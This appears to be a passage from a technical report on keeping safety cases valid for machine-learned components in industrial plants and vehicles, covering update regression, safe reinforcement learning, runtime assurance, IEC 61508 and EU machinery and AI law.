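An annual review is therefore too slow by itself. It works better to write down the assumptions behind each protection and recheck them after events such as a new official warning, a new remote connection, a change of AI supplier or an unexplained trip. For example, a plant might assume that outsiders can't get into its private cellular network. Attackers entered the smaller Polish heat and power plant through such a network, which CERT Polska (2026) established only after investigating for more than three months. Plants that rely on similar networks should no longer make that assumption.

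Plants should also look for undocumented connections. MeriTalk quotes CISA's warning that suppliers and contractors sometimes install cellular modems that appear in no records. Searching the cabinets may reveal more than reviewing the network diagram again.

The threat model needs protection, because it lists the plant's weak points. Several weeks after the second Triton shutdown, the alleged attacker went back into the company's business network and searched a file server for information on how the refinery had responded, according to Dark Reading.

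## How can an AI system be updated, or keep learning, without losing its safety guarantee?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned model, that evidence applies to one version under one set of conditions, so when a patch changes the model, some of the earlier test results no longer apply.

A safety case can also become invalid when the model is left unchanged, because the conditions it operates in change. Deposits build up in the reactor's cooling jacket, the factory buys new workwear, or someone publishes a pattern that fools the person detector. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* concludes that certifying a single snapshot before deployment is poorly suited to such systems.

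### Four ways to handle change

| Approach | What may change | Evidence that survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing in the model | All of it, while conditions stay the same | Conditions don't stay the same |
| Periodic retraining | The whole model, at each release | Hazard analysis and tests of other parts | Each release needs new tests |
| Changes agreed in advance | Behaviour within declared limits | Also tests outside those limits, if behaviour there stays the same | Changes spread beyond the limits |
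| Continuous learning inside a verified layer | The model, at any time | The proof of the layer | No lasting evidence about the model itself |

The safety guarantee is easiest to defend for a frozen model, provided that the plant takes the model out of service when drift tests show that conditions have changed.

Periodic retraining takes much less work when a tool can repeat a proof on each new version. For example, the small coolant network y = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2) provably never goes negative for x between 0 and 3. Suppose retraining multiplies the second term by 2.5. At x = 3, y is then 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the tool rejects the new version before it reaches the reactor. A camera-based detector is too large for such a proof and needs new tests after each retraining.

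Continuous learning relies on the Simplex argument that a verified backup and switch protect the equipment however badly the AI performs. But under TR 5469, a model may keep learning in operation only at usage level D, and the reactor's AI controller is at level C. Even at level D, people may want to keep control of updates. In the architecture that Flehmig and colleagues adapted for their hydrogen forecast, a human supervisor triggers each update, but their demonstration did not include the updating component.

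### Better on average, worse where it matters

Suppose the vehicle's old detector is wrong in 1.0% of cases and the new one in 0.8%, but 0.5% of all cases were right before and are now wrong. In 10,000 cases, the old version makes 100 errors. The new one corrects 70 of them, repeats 30 and adds 50, for a total of 80, so the average error rate shows only the net drop of 20. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls the 50 new errors negative flips and the 70 corrections positive flips.

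Whether the update is an improvement depends on which errors it exchanged. In this invented breakdown, a missed person counts 100 times as much as a needless stop for a pallet:

| Version | Needless stops | Missed people | All errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1,090 |
| New | 60 | 20 | 80 | 2,060 |

The new version makes a fifth fewer errors but misses twice as many people. Weighting the errors reveals this, but a single weighted total still allows trade-offs. With these weights, a version that avoided 1,100 needless stops could miss ten more people and still score better. A company should therefore set a separate limit for each serious hazard and use the weighted total only to choose between versions that meet all the limits.

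Rare hazards also need their own test sets. If one case in 1,000 involves a kneeling person, a test of 10,000 cases contains about ten. If the miss rate for kneeling people rose from 2% to 8%, the expected number of misses in that test would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, a change too small to detect reliably. In a dedicated set of 300 kneeling people, the expected number would rise from 6 to 24.

Measurements on language models suggest that hidden regression is common. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) updated models for one subject and compared their answers to multiple-choice questions from eleven domains before and after. After one medical update, accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong, which implies that about 3.3% went from right to wrong. A company that looked only at accuracy would have approved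 this update. A person detector may behave differently.

Negative flips can affect cases that the old model got right with high confidence, as well as borderline ones, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign identifies them across language models. The dependable way to find them is to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results one by one.

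An update can also raise the risk by making a machine more active. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots that handle objects, fine-tuned three robot policies on data with safety labels. The share of runs with a safety violation fell for all three when counting only runs in which the robot engaged with its task. But the robots engaged about twice as often, so the share of all runs with a violation rose from 16.7% to 23.8% for one policy and from 16.8% to 37.3% for another. If an update let the factory vehicle use aisles it used to avoid, and it met twice as many people but missed a 20% smaller share of them, it would miss 60% more people.

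### One update, step by step

Suppose the laser scanner stops a vehicle in front of a kneeling fitter, and the log shows that the detector had reported a box. This is a good trigger for an update because it identifies a specific error. Yang and Wang propose collecting such logged violations for retraining and new monitor rules, though their experiment did not test this. Other triggers are less obvious. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a safety claim can lapse without any visible failure, for example after someone recalibrates a sensor or gives the machine a new tool or payload.

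In the impact analysis, engineers trace which claims in the safety case depend on the part they want to change. A new detector doesn't affect the brake tests or the scanner's failure rate, but its miss rate needs new evidence, as do the thresholds of any monitor that uses the network's internal values. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that a changed component may need only local checks if it keeps its agreed interface, while a changed interface can invalidate claims elsewhere. For example, if the new detector takes 0.2 seconds longer per image, a vehicle at 2 m/s travels 0.4 m further before braking, so engineers have to recalculate its safety distances.

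Next they check the data. They have to confirm the labels and source of the new images, and keep test images out of the training set. The mix of examples matters too. In *HazardArena* (2026), a real robot arm whose model had trained only on safe tasks completed 46.0% of those tasks, but also 39.6% of closely matched hazardous ones, such as mixing cleaning products. Adding examples of refusal to the training data cut hazardous completions to 0.4%, while safe completions stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

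Retraining usually produces several candidates, which weakens the tests that follow. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing the final test, and developers try 20 unsafe models, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The developers should therefore choose a candidate using other data and use the final test only once. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also recommends that whoever proposes an update should not have the authority to approve it. The regression tests then compare the candidate with the old version on each hazard.

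A candidate that passes can run on the vehicles alongside the old version, receiving the same images but controlling nothing. If 100 vehicles each meet ten people an hour for 16 hours a day, they have 16,000 encounters daily. If the two versions disagree in 1.2% of these, as in the worked example, staff would have 192 cases a day to review. They would learn which version was right in those cases, but they wouldn't find people whom both versions missed.

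Engineers learn less from parallel running when the system is a controller. If the new reactor controller proposes less coolant than the old one supplies, the resulting temperature shows only the effect of the old controller's command. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of 3D printing, found that most research on updates has the same gap, because it checks accuracy offline and doesn't establish that the equipment stays stable while the updated model controls it.

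A staged release limits the harm from faults the tests missed. Suppose the new version has one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours. A month on five vehicles would produce 2.4 such failures on average, compared with 48 on the whole fleet. A month without a failure on those five vehicles would be weak evidence of safety, however, because 2,400 failure-free hours support only a claim of less than one failure per 800 hours.

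Finally, the company should keep the old version ready to load and decide beforehand which events will trigger a return to it. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) uses versioning and rollback for robot skills and enforces its safety limits between the skill module and the motors, so the limits do not depend on the skill.

Reloading the old software doesn't undo what the new version did to the equipment. For example, if a new reactor controller has overcooled the vessel, unreacted feed has built up, and the old AI controller may never have started from that state. The plant should switch to the conventional controller first and return to the old AI only when the reactor is back to normal. If the update closed a security hole, reloading the old software also reopens it.

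### Changes agreed in advance

A company can shorten this procedure by agreeing in advance what an update may change. Usama and Qadir note that the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications this way. They propose a test of whether an update stayed within its limits. Before training, the developer declares a region E of inputs where behaviour may change and publishes a digital fingerprint of that declaration, so nobody can redraw the region afterwards. The leakage is then

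λ = probability that the decision changes, given that the input lies outside E.

Measuring how often decisions change outside E requires no correct answers, because the test only compares two models. For the vehicle, E might be "people who kneel or crouch". To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 10,000 changes outside E, the company needs about 30,000 encounters without a change, which takes two days of running both models in parallel on the fleet. Successive encounters resemble each other, so a careful company would run the test for longer. The company also has to identify who is kneeling or crouching without relying on the detector under test.

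Ordinary training fails this test badly. In the experiments, only about 7 to 36% of the decisions that changed after a narrow update lay inside the declared region. Training that also penalised departures from the old model's decisions on unlabelled examples cut leakage three- to sevenfold for several kinds of update. Usama and Qadir could then use a few hundred to a few thousand samples to certify that leakage was below 5%. This is useful progress, but unexplained changes in one decision out of 20 would hardly be acceptable in a safety function.

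The method did not work for open-ended chat. Even when the model was unchanged, processing the requests in different groups changed the substance of 11 to 21% of its answers. An assistant that writes free-text advice for operators would have the same problem.

Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each change 1% of decisions outside their declared regions could together change up to 10%. Each new version therefore needs to be compared with the version in the original safety case as well as with the previous version.

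### Learning while in control

A controller that uses reinforcement learning on real equipment has to act before it knows all the consequences. The simplest protection subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks a limit. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that this gives no hard guarantee that the controller will stay within the limits at any individual step.

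Stronger methods start from a cautious controller that already works. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a cost budget. Before each action, the software adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious controller. If the budget is 10 and the run has already cost 4, an action with a predicted cost of 5 may go ahead, but for one with a predicted cost of 7 the cautious controller takes over. This resembles Simplex, except that the prediction comes from a learned model whose uncertainty the software has to estimate.

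Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sample many models of how the equipment might behave and accept a new policy only if it stays within the limit in all of them. This requires at least one model to be close to the equipment's true behavior. If each model has a 1% chance of being close, about 300 models give 95% confidence that at least one is, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead restricts how training updates the policy, so that the policy stays within the limit with high probability.

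Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a few settings of an ordinary controller and tries only values it predicts to be safe. Suppose the reactor's peak temperature is 96 °C with the controller constant K at 0.3, and engineers assume that the peak changes by at most 2 °C for every 0.1 change in K. To keep the peak from exceeding 98 °C, the software may try values from 0.2 to 0.4. If the peak really changes by 5 °C per 0.1, one of those trials could reach 101 °C and set off the trip. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites a 2019 study that reported such violations after researchers had set the statistical model wrongly. By contrast, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports 200 rounds of tuning a robot controller without a violation.

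| Method | Condition for the guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behind a filter that can always stop the vehicle | Standstill is safe, and the filter predicts braking correctly | Simulated car, no violations |
| Cost budget with a cautious fallback | Safe starting policy, smooth dynamics, reliable uncertainty estimates | Real model race car, five training runs |
| Safe in every sampled model | Safe starting policy, and a class of models that includes the real equipment | Real model race car, three training runs |
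| Restricted policy updates | Safe starting policy | Humanoid and drone, both trained in simulation |
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | Safe starting settings, correct assumptions about how results vary | 200 rounds of tuning |

The first row is the simulated car from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. The race cars offer the best evidence here, because they learned on real hardware and the researchers recorded violations throughout. In the test by Wendl and colleagues, a remote-controlled car that had to reach a point behind three tyres roughly doubled its starting score, and its average cost stayed within the limit from the first round to the last. The car tested by Vignola and colleagues also stayed within its limit, while a version that used the average prediction had higher costs during learning. Both teams used groups of neural networks on the hardware, but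 the proof by Vignola and colleagues covers a different kind of model, and the one by Wendl and colleagues assumes reliable uncertainty estimates.

The larger problem for functional safety is that these guarantees limit only the expected total cost of a run, which Vignola and colleagues measured as the energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. Such a limit still allows some collisions, which is reasonable for tyres but not for people in an aisle. Both teams list limits on particular states, rather than on the total, as future work.

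Industrial users therefore still need a fixed layer around the learning component. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested a heating controller in an occupied house. The controller first imitated the old one, then improved gradually. A fixed rule barred set points below 17 °C, whatever the controller had learned.

Starting training from a conventional control law reduces risk but doesn't remove it. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) built such a law into a network before training and left out random exploration. On a simulated pendulum, the network's average cost before training was 271, compared with 1,587 for a network with random starting weights. But the conventional law failed badly in two of the ten test runs, and those failures were fixed only by training.

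### Forgetting rare hazards

A network that learns new conditions can lose what it learned about old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a company retrains its person detector every month on images from the last three months, and the factory has one maintenance week a year. For about nine months of the year, the training data contain no images from a maintenance week, so the detector may no longer detect kneeling fitters when the next one begins.

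*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated robots. A running robot had to stay below a speed limit while the researchers repeatedly removed and restored one of its legs. Safety cost measures speeding during training, and forgetting is the share of learned performance that was missing when a condition returned.

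| Training method | Final reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| With a safety constraint | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| With protection of old knowledge | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| With a safety penalty and protection | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

The safety constraint greatly reduced speeding but made the robot forget more. Penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, to protect old knowledge, did little for safety on its own. Combining this protection with a safety penalty worked best in this test. But with a robot arm that had to work around a coffee mug without tipping it, the combination completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the method with a safety constraint.

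That constrained method's violations jumped when the arm switched to a new task, and again when the same task came back later, although the rule about the mug never changed. A plant should therefore expect the most violations just after a change of product or equipment, and could run the conventional controller during that time.

The simplest remedy for a detector is to keep a permanent set of examples of rare hazards. Every retraining includes these examples, and every release must pass a separate test on similar ones. This protects the detector's performance only on hazards that somebody has put in the set.

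### Safety cases that follow operation

A safety case can also take in evidence from daily use. Engineers attach a safety performance indicator to a claim, which is a measurement with a threshold that shows when the claim may no longer hold. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide the confidence in each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

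belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. In operation, the indicator checks ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation when the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. If three of the ten frames were violations, adding them to the old counts would lower the belief only to 0.955, so a large test record would hide a new problem. The method therefore also moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. If it moved a quarter of the belief, the belief would fall to about 0.72, then recover slowly over frames without violations.

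This works as an early warning but not as a failure probability, because one badly placed cone can affect all ten frames. The demonstration also ran in a simulator that provided the true position of every cone. The factory vehicle lacks this data, but it could count how often the scanner triggers a stop for an object that the detector didn't report.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) goes further by recalculating the risk of the whole system during operation. It estimates the chance of a wrong output by measuring how much current inputs differ from the training data, so it would probably miss errors on inputs that resemble that data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes practical obstacles, including too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically and a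 lack of common standards.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose managing a robot's permission to operate by how far it has moved from its certified state. If B is the certified region and S(t) the current state, the difference is

Δ(t) = the shortest distance from S(t) to any point in B.

Eide and Holt track how far a robot differs from its certified state in its model, abilities, performance at work and surroundings. The difference is zero while the robot stays inside the certified region. Because they compare the robot with its certified state rather than its previous version, small updates can't add up unnoticed. If the surroundings have changed, the robot needs a new certification, since the old one describes a different workplace.

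The proposal is to judge a robot by its worst confirmed behaviour rather than its average. A single bad reading is quarantined until a second reading or a sensor check confirms it, because sensor faults would otherwise gradually remove all the robot's permissions. Confirmed problems automatically narrow the permitted tasks and conditions, but only people can widen them again.

Eide and Holt say they have not tested any of this on real or simulated data. They also leave open how to combine such different measurements into a distance, and whether the mechanism that withdraws permission needs its own safety integrity level. If people rely on that mechanism to slow a vehicle, it performs a safety function and would need one.

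### When a fix cannot wait

A full update takes weeks, but a new attack may arrive within days. Suppose someone publishes a jacket pattern that hides people from the vehicle's detector, and full testing of a fix takes three weeks. If the company guesses that there is a 2% chance each week of somebody wearing the pattern near a vehicle, waiting for the tested fix carries a risk of about 6%. Releasing a patch the next day might carry almost the same risk, a 5% chance of a hidden regression, but that figure is also a guess.

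Narrowing the operating envelope avoids most of this choice. The vehicles can slow to 1 m/s and stop for anything the scanner detects, so stopping doesn't depend on the pattern. If driving at full speed takes up half the time of each job, jobs will take 50% longer for three weeks. The company can use that time to test the patch properly.

The narrower envelope must lie within conditions the safety case already covers. Lowering the reactor's temperature, for example, lets unreacted feed build up, even though it looks cautious. Returning to the conventional controller would be safer, because the plant already has safety evidence for it.

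Sometimes even the restricted equipment can't run without a fix, such as when an attacker can already reach the controller. The company can prepare by keeping its hazard test sets ready to run overnight. It could then release the patch temporarily to a few vehicles in the narrow envelope and finish the remaining tests before the release's expiry date.

Restoring normal operation needs a plan as well. Eide and Holt suggest starting by having people confirm every consequential action before the robot carries it out. A supervised trial and an audit of the cause would follow, and a robot that had lost its permission completely would need a new certification. They argue that without a clear way back to normal operation, operators would have a reason to hide problems instead of correcting them.

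## What do standards and law require before AI may carry a safety function?

A certifier needs rules for checking a robot before its first use and after an update. For functional safety, most of those rules come from IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, before deep networks became the usual way to recognise people in camera images.

### AI in the 2010 edition

Part 3 of IEC 61508 grades software techniques in tables by safety integrity level (SIL). *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points out that one table grades the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself after a fault, gets the same grade. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work*, the table has no recommendation for or against using AI to correct faults. Developers may still use a technique graded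 "not recommended", but they have to justify it to the assessor.

The same table recommends graceful degradation, which the safety consultant Houtermans (2026) describes in *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* as a move to a defined configuration after a fault. For example, when dust shortens its detection range, the vehicle slows to 0.6 m/s, a speed engineers calculated beforehand. An AI that corrected faults would choose its own response when the fault occurred, so nobody could have checked that response in advance. Braband and Schäbe, who work for a railway manufacturer and a certification company, say this would make the control system unpredictable.

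Part 7 of the standard is much more favorable to AI and describes it as a very efficient aid to forecasting and correcting faults. Its stated reason is that the rules might come directly from the specification, so engineers can check them against it. This reason fits an expert system better than a network trained on images.

Neither passage covers the vehicle's person detector, which doesn't repair faults in the control system. Braband and Schäbe conclude that AI in the control function itself is a feature of the system, so the "not recommended" grade doesn't determine whether such AI may be used. The 2010 edition neither forbids such a detector nor explains how to assess one.

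### Why a SIL is hard to claim for a model

IEC 61508 accepts that engineers generally can't quantify systematic failures. A developer who meets all its requirements for a given safety integrity level may treat the target failure rate as achieved, without measuring how often a program, such as the one that trips a reactor, fails. This works because engineers have long experience with the required measures, such as reviews, structured design and module tests.

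A learned model would need its own list of trusted measures. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers adding tables of AI measures, graded by SIL, to the standard, but favours assurance cases (also called safety cases), in which the developer argues that one particular system is safe. According to the paper, the new measures would have to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for ordinary software at the same SIL, and AI can hardly meet such claims in practice.

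Braband and Schäbe would keep the SIL but treat the model's mistakes as random failures and count them against the allowance for hardware failures. Suppose the vehicle's protective stop has to meet SIL 2, which allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and the designers give half of that to the detector. If the vehicle meets ten people an hour who have no other protection, the detector may miss at most one person in 20 million. Showing this by testing would take about 60 million encounters without a miss. A fleet of 100 vehicles with a total of 16,000 encounters a day would need about ten years, and the model would have to stay unchanged throughout.

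Braband and Schäbe therefore want the assessor to analyse the model itself, which requires the developer to disclose it. The assessor would check that the type of model suits the problem, that the training data reflect real use and that the developer can detect outliers. Any mistakes on the training data would also need an explanation, because one mislabelled example can represent a whole region of similar cases.

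They demonstrate this on a deliberately simple classifier that sorts objects by a single measured value. Suppose the values for people and pallets are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are six standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages misses about one person in 740. If the developer estimates the averages from too few examples and sets the threshold half a standard deviation too close to the people, it misses about one in 160. An assessor can calculate all of this, including the uncertainty from the small sample, but not for a camera image with a million pixels, because nobody knows the distributions.

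Treating the mistakes as random is also a problem. Missing the kneeling fitter is a systematic failure, so the average miss rate holds only while the mix of situations stays the same. Braband and Schäbe partly address this by requiring every copy of the system to work in an environment similar to the one it was trained in, but a maintenance week would break that condition even within a single factory.

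### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. National committees received a draft for voting in February 2025, and IEC registered the final text of the software part on 1 June 2026. The final vote closed on 13 November. In mid-November, the IEC (2026) catalogue entry still listed the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027, but that forecast predates the final vote.

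The draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adopts the technology classes from TR 5469. These range from class I, where existing safety methods are enough, to class III, where none are adequate. The draft applies fully to class I software, and to class II software together with the requirements in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III.

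The draft of Part 3 that BSI put out for comment is less clear. Its sentence on scope names classes II and III after class I, but the wording is too garbled to tell whether it includes class III, excludes it or attaches conditions to it.

The official summary of the final Part 1 doesn't resolve this. It lists a clarification of the scope for AI and references to outside guidance, but doesn't mention class III. IEC's list of ten changes in the final Part 3 doesn't mention AI. It includes guidance on "data driven systems", but that term refers to software that engineers configure with data, and the 2010 edition already had an annex on it. One listed change, the addition of requirements on regression testing, will still matter for learned models.

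If the final scope follows the draft of Part 1, a large camera-based network in class III will still have no route to a SIL under IEC 61508. A small coolant network in class II could qualify for one, but its developer would also need to apply TS 22440.

That specification, TS 22440, is behind schedule. ISO/IEC still had its worked examples at the committee-draft stage in April 2026, so IEC 61508, due in early 2027, could refer class II developers to an incomplete document. TS 22440 will have more authority than TR 5469, which contains no requirements, but it will rank below a full international standard. Standards bodies use technical specifications to publish new knowledge before everyone agrees on it.

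A company can also use the AI system for a smaller risk reduction. The draft doesn't cover a system that can make the risk tolerable on its own and whose required integrity is below SIL 1. A person detector would fall outside the standard if it only had to make collisions five times rarer and no other protection were needed. The company would still have to show that the detector achieves this reduction, but that takes far less evidence than any SIL.

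### From standards to law

IEC 61508 is voluntary. In the European Union, a standard gains legal weight when the Union lists it as harmonised with a particular law. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard in full may presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *AI at work* noted in 2021 that IEC 61508 was not on the list for machinery, though manufacturers often used it where no harmonised standard applied. IEC 61508 influences machines mostly through the machinery standards IEC 62061 and ISO 13849.

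The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It covers machines, so it matters more for the vehicle than for the reactor.

Manufacturers may still assess the conformity of most machines themselves. However, the regulation requires them to involve an independent assessor, known as a notified body, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for machines with such systems built in. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve and supervise the manufacturer's quality system, or check each machine. If the learning system is built into a machine, this requirement applies only to that system, not to other parts such as the vehicle's forks.

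The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly has it. A detector that learned from images before delivery and then stays frozen arguably doesn't, because its behaviour no longer evolves, but one could also argue that any machine-learned behaviour evolved by itself at some point. According to *AI at work*, the 2021 proposal referred more broadly to AI-based safety functions. Most of the person detectors discussed so far would be frozen, so a manufacturer should settle with a notified body early whether the term covers them.

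### Limits, logs and modifications

The regulation also restricts what a machine may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time.

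The vehicle's AI may therefore learn which aisle is quickest at noon, but it may not learn to shorten its stopping distance because a shorter one usually works. The simplest way to comply is probably to use the fixed, verified layer from the Simplex architecture, since the learning component can't change it.

The control system must be able to keep a log of interventions and new versions of the safety software for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

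The second rule leaves a lot to interpretation. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second for 16 hours a day makes about 210 million a year. Storing 100 bytes for each takes 21 gigabytes, while storing a 100-kilobyte image for each takes 21 terabytes. If the detector mistook a fitter for a box, the short record would contain only "box", and an investigator would need the image to see the mistake. A sensible compromise would be to store a short record of every decision and keep the images from a few seconds before and after each emergency stop or disagreement between sensors. This would still lose the images of any error that triggered neither.

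After a machine is delivered, the main legal question is whether a change to it counts as a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties and must reassess the machine's conformity.

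This definition is easier to apply to a company that fits a bigger motor than to a factory that retrains the vehicle's detector on its own images. If the new version misses twice as many people, the risk has clearly increased, but the obvious remedy is to restore the old version, and that doesn't require a new guard. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the retraining was a substantial modification. An update planned by the manufacturer isn't a substantial modification, but if a notified body approved the design, the manufacturer must tell that body about changes that may affect conformity.

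### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

The EU also has a general AI law, the AI Act, which sets strict duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the original plan, makers of machines with AI safety components would have had to comply with both laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime.

The duties are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it. The added requirements must reflect those in the AI Act, such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

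The legislators did this because the two laws might overlap. They wanted simpler rules for a sector with its own long-established system, while keeping the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine, but says the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

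The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. Its article for Social Europe describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. The confederation argues that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules for two years, even though the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the confederation says standards only explain how to meet requirements that are already in law.

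The last point is correct, but the two-year gap needs context because the same regulation postponed the AI Act's own duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Machinery would have had no binding high-risk duties before that date even if it had stayed under the Act. The original date was 2 August 2027, so workers lose one year, in other product sectors as well as in machinery. The article also states that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This is fair for training data and bias, but the regulation does have the rules on self-evolving behaviour described above, including the recording of decisions. The unions' driver might still not see the record, since the law requires it only so that authorities can check conformity.

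The stronger worry is that the delegated acts might be late or weak. The AI Act's duties would have applied automatically, but the new ones apply only if the Commission writes them. Parliament and the Council of the EU then have two months to object, which they can extend by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission has to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028.

### Who decides what a safety component is?

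Regulation 2026/1744 also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under the old wording, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. The new wording adds that a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. In the preamble, the legislators explain that the provider determines this purpose, and they exclude systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance, optimisation, automation or convenience.

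The unions fear that further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. Under the present wording, a brake meant to prevent collisions still qualifies. Products with two uses are borderline cases. For example, a supplier could sell a person detector as a convenience feature that helps the vehicle plan smoother routes, and a factory could then rely on it to protect people.

The second half of the old definition still applies, so a component can also qualify because its failure is dangerous. Read literally, this could include an AI controller meant only to raise a machine's output, if a wrong command can hurt someone. But the preamble stresses that the definition should not extend too far.

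An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product is also of a kind that requires third-party assessment. It is still unclear whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving. If a frozen person detector doesn't, the vehicle may not need a notified body, and the detector may then fall outside the new high-risk requirements as well. The delegated acts could settle this question, and the answer would probably affect more products than any other detail in them.

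### The United States and India

American law places most of the duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Industrial machines generally need no government approval before sale. Voluntary standards give more detailed requirements, and courts and inspectors can use them to judge what an employer should have known.

Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on the last part of the R15.08 series, which covers the responsibilities of companies that operate mobile robots. This focus makes sense because these companies are the first to notice when conditions such as lighting and traffic change after delivery. Another American standard, UL 4600, requires developers of autonomous vehicles to provide a safety case. Braband and Schäbe noted that its 2019 draft sets out what a developer has to argue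 but not how, and that the draft's preface warns that conformance doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TR 5469 as a national document in June 2024, but the text is still guidance and is not binding by itself.

A manufacturer selling the same vehicle in all three markets would probably design it for the EU, because the evidence prepared for a notified body could also support an American safety case. An American user manual would do little to satisfy a notified body.

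### Has anyone certified a learned model?

Braband and Schäbe wrote in 2020 that they knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. Their statement doesn't rule out later approvals, because it is now old and certifiers don't usually publish the arguments they accept. More recent prototypes, such as the robot safety system by Huang and colleagues and the Siemens humanoid cell, also fall short of certification.

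Manufacturers can already certify equipment around a model, and it is easy to mistake this for approval of the model. An advertisement for a "SIL 2 AI system" could refer to any of these parts:

| Certified part | What the certificate can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Processor that runs the model | Few dangerous hardware failures | Whether the model recognises a kneeling fitter |
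| Monitor or switching logic | The rule works as specified | Dangerous errors that the rule doesn't cover |
| Person detector, including its model | A miss rate under stated conditions | Other conditions and later versions |
| Whole protective stop, from camera to brakes | The safety function in the stated use | Changes to the factory or the vehicle |

The first row follows from the hardware note in the draft of IEC 61508. A processor could meet the hardware requirements for SIL 2 while running a class III network that nobody has assessed. The draft also warns that applying the standard to part of a safety function doesn't give that part a final SIL.

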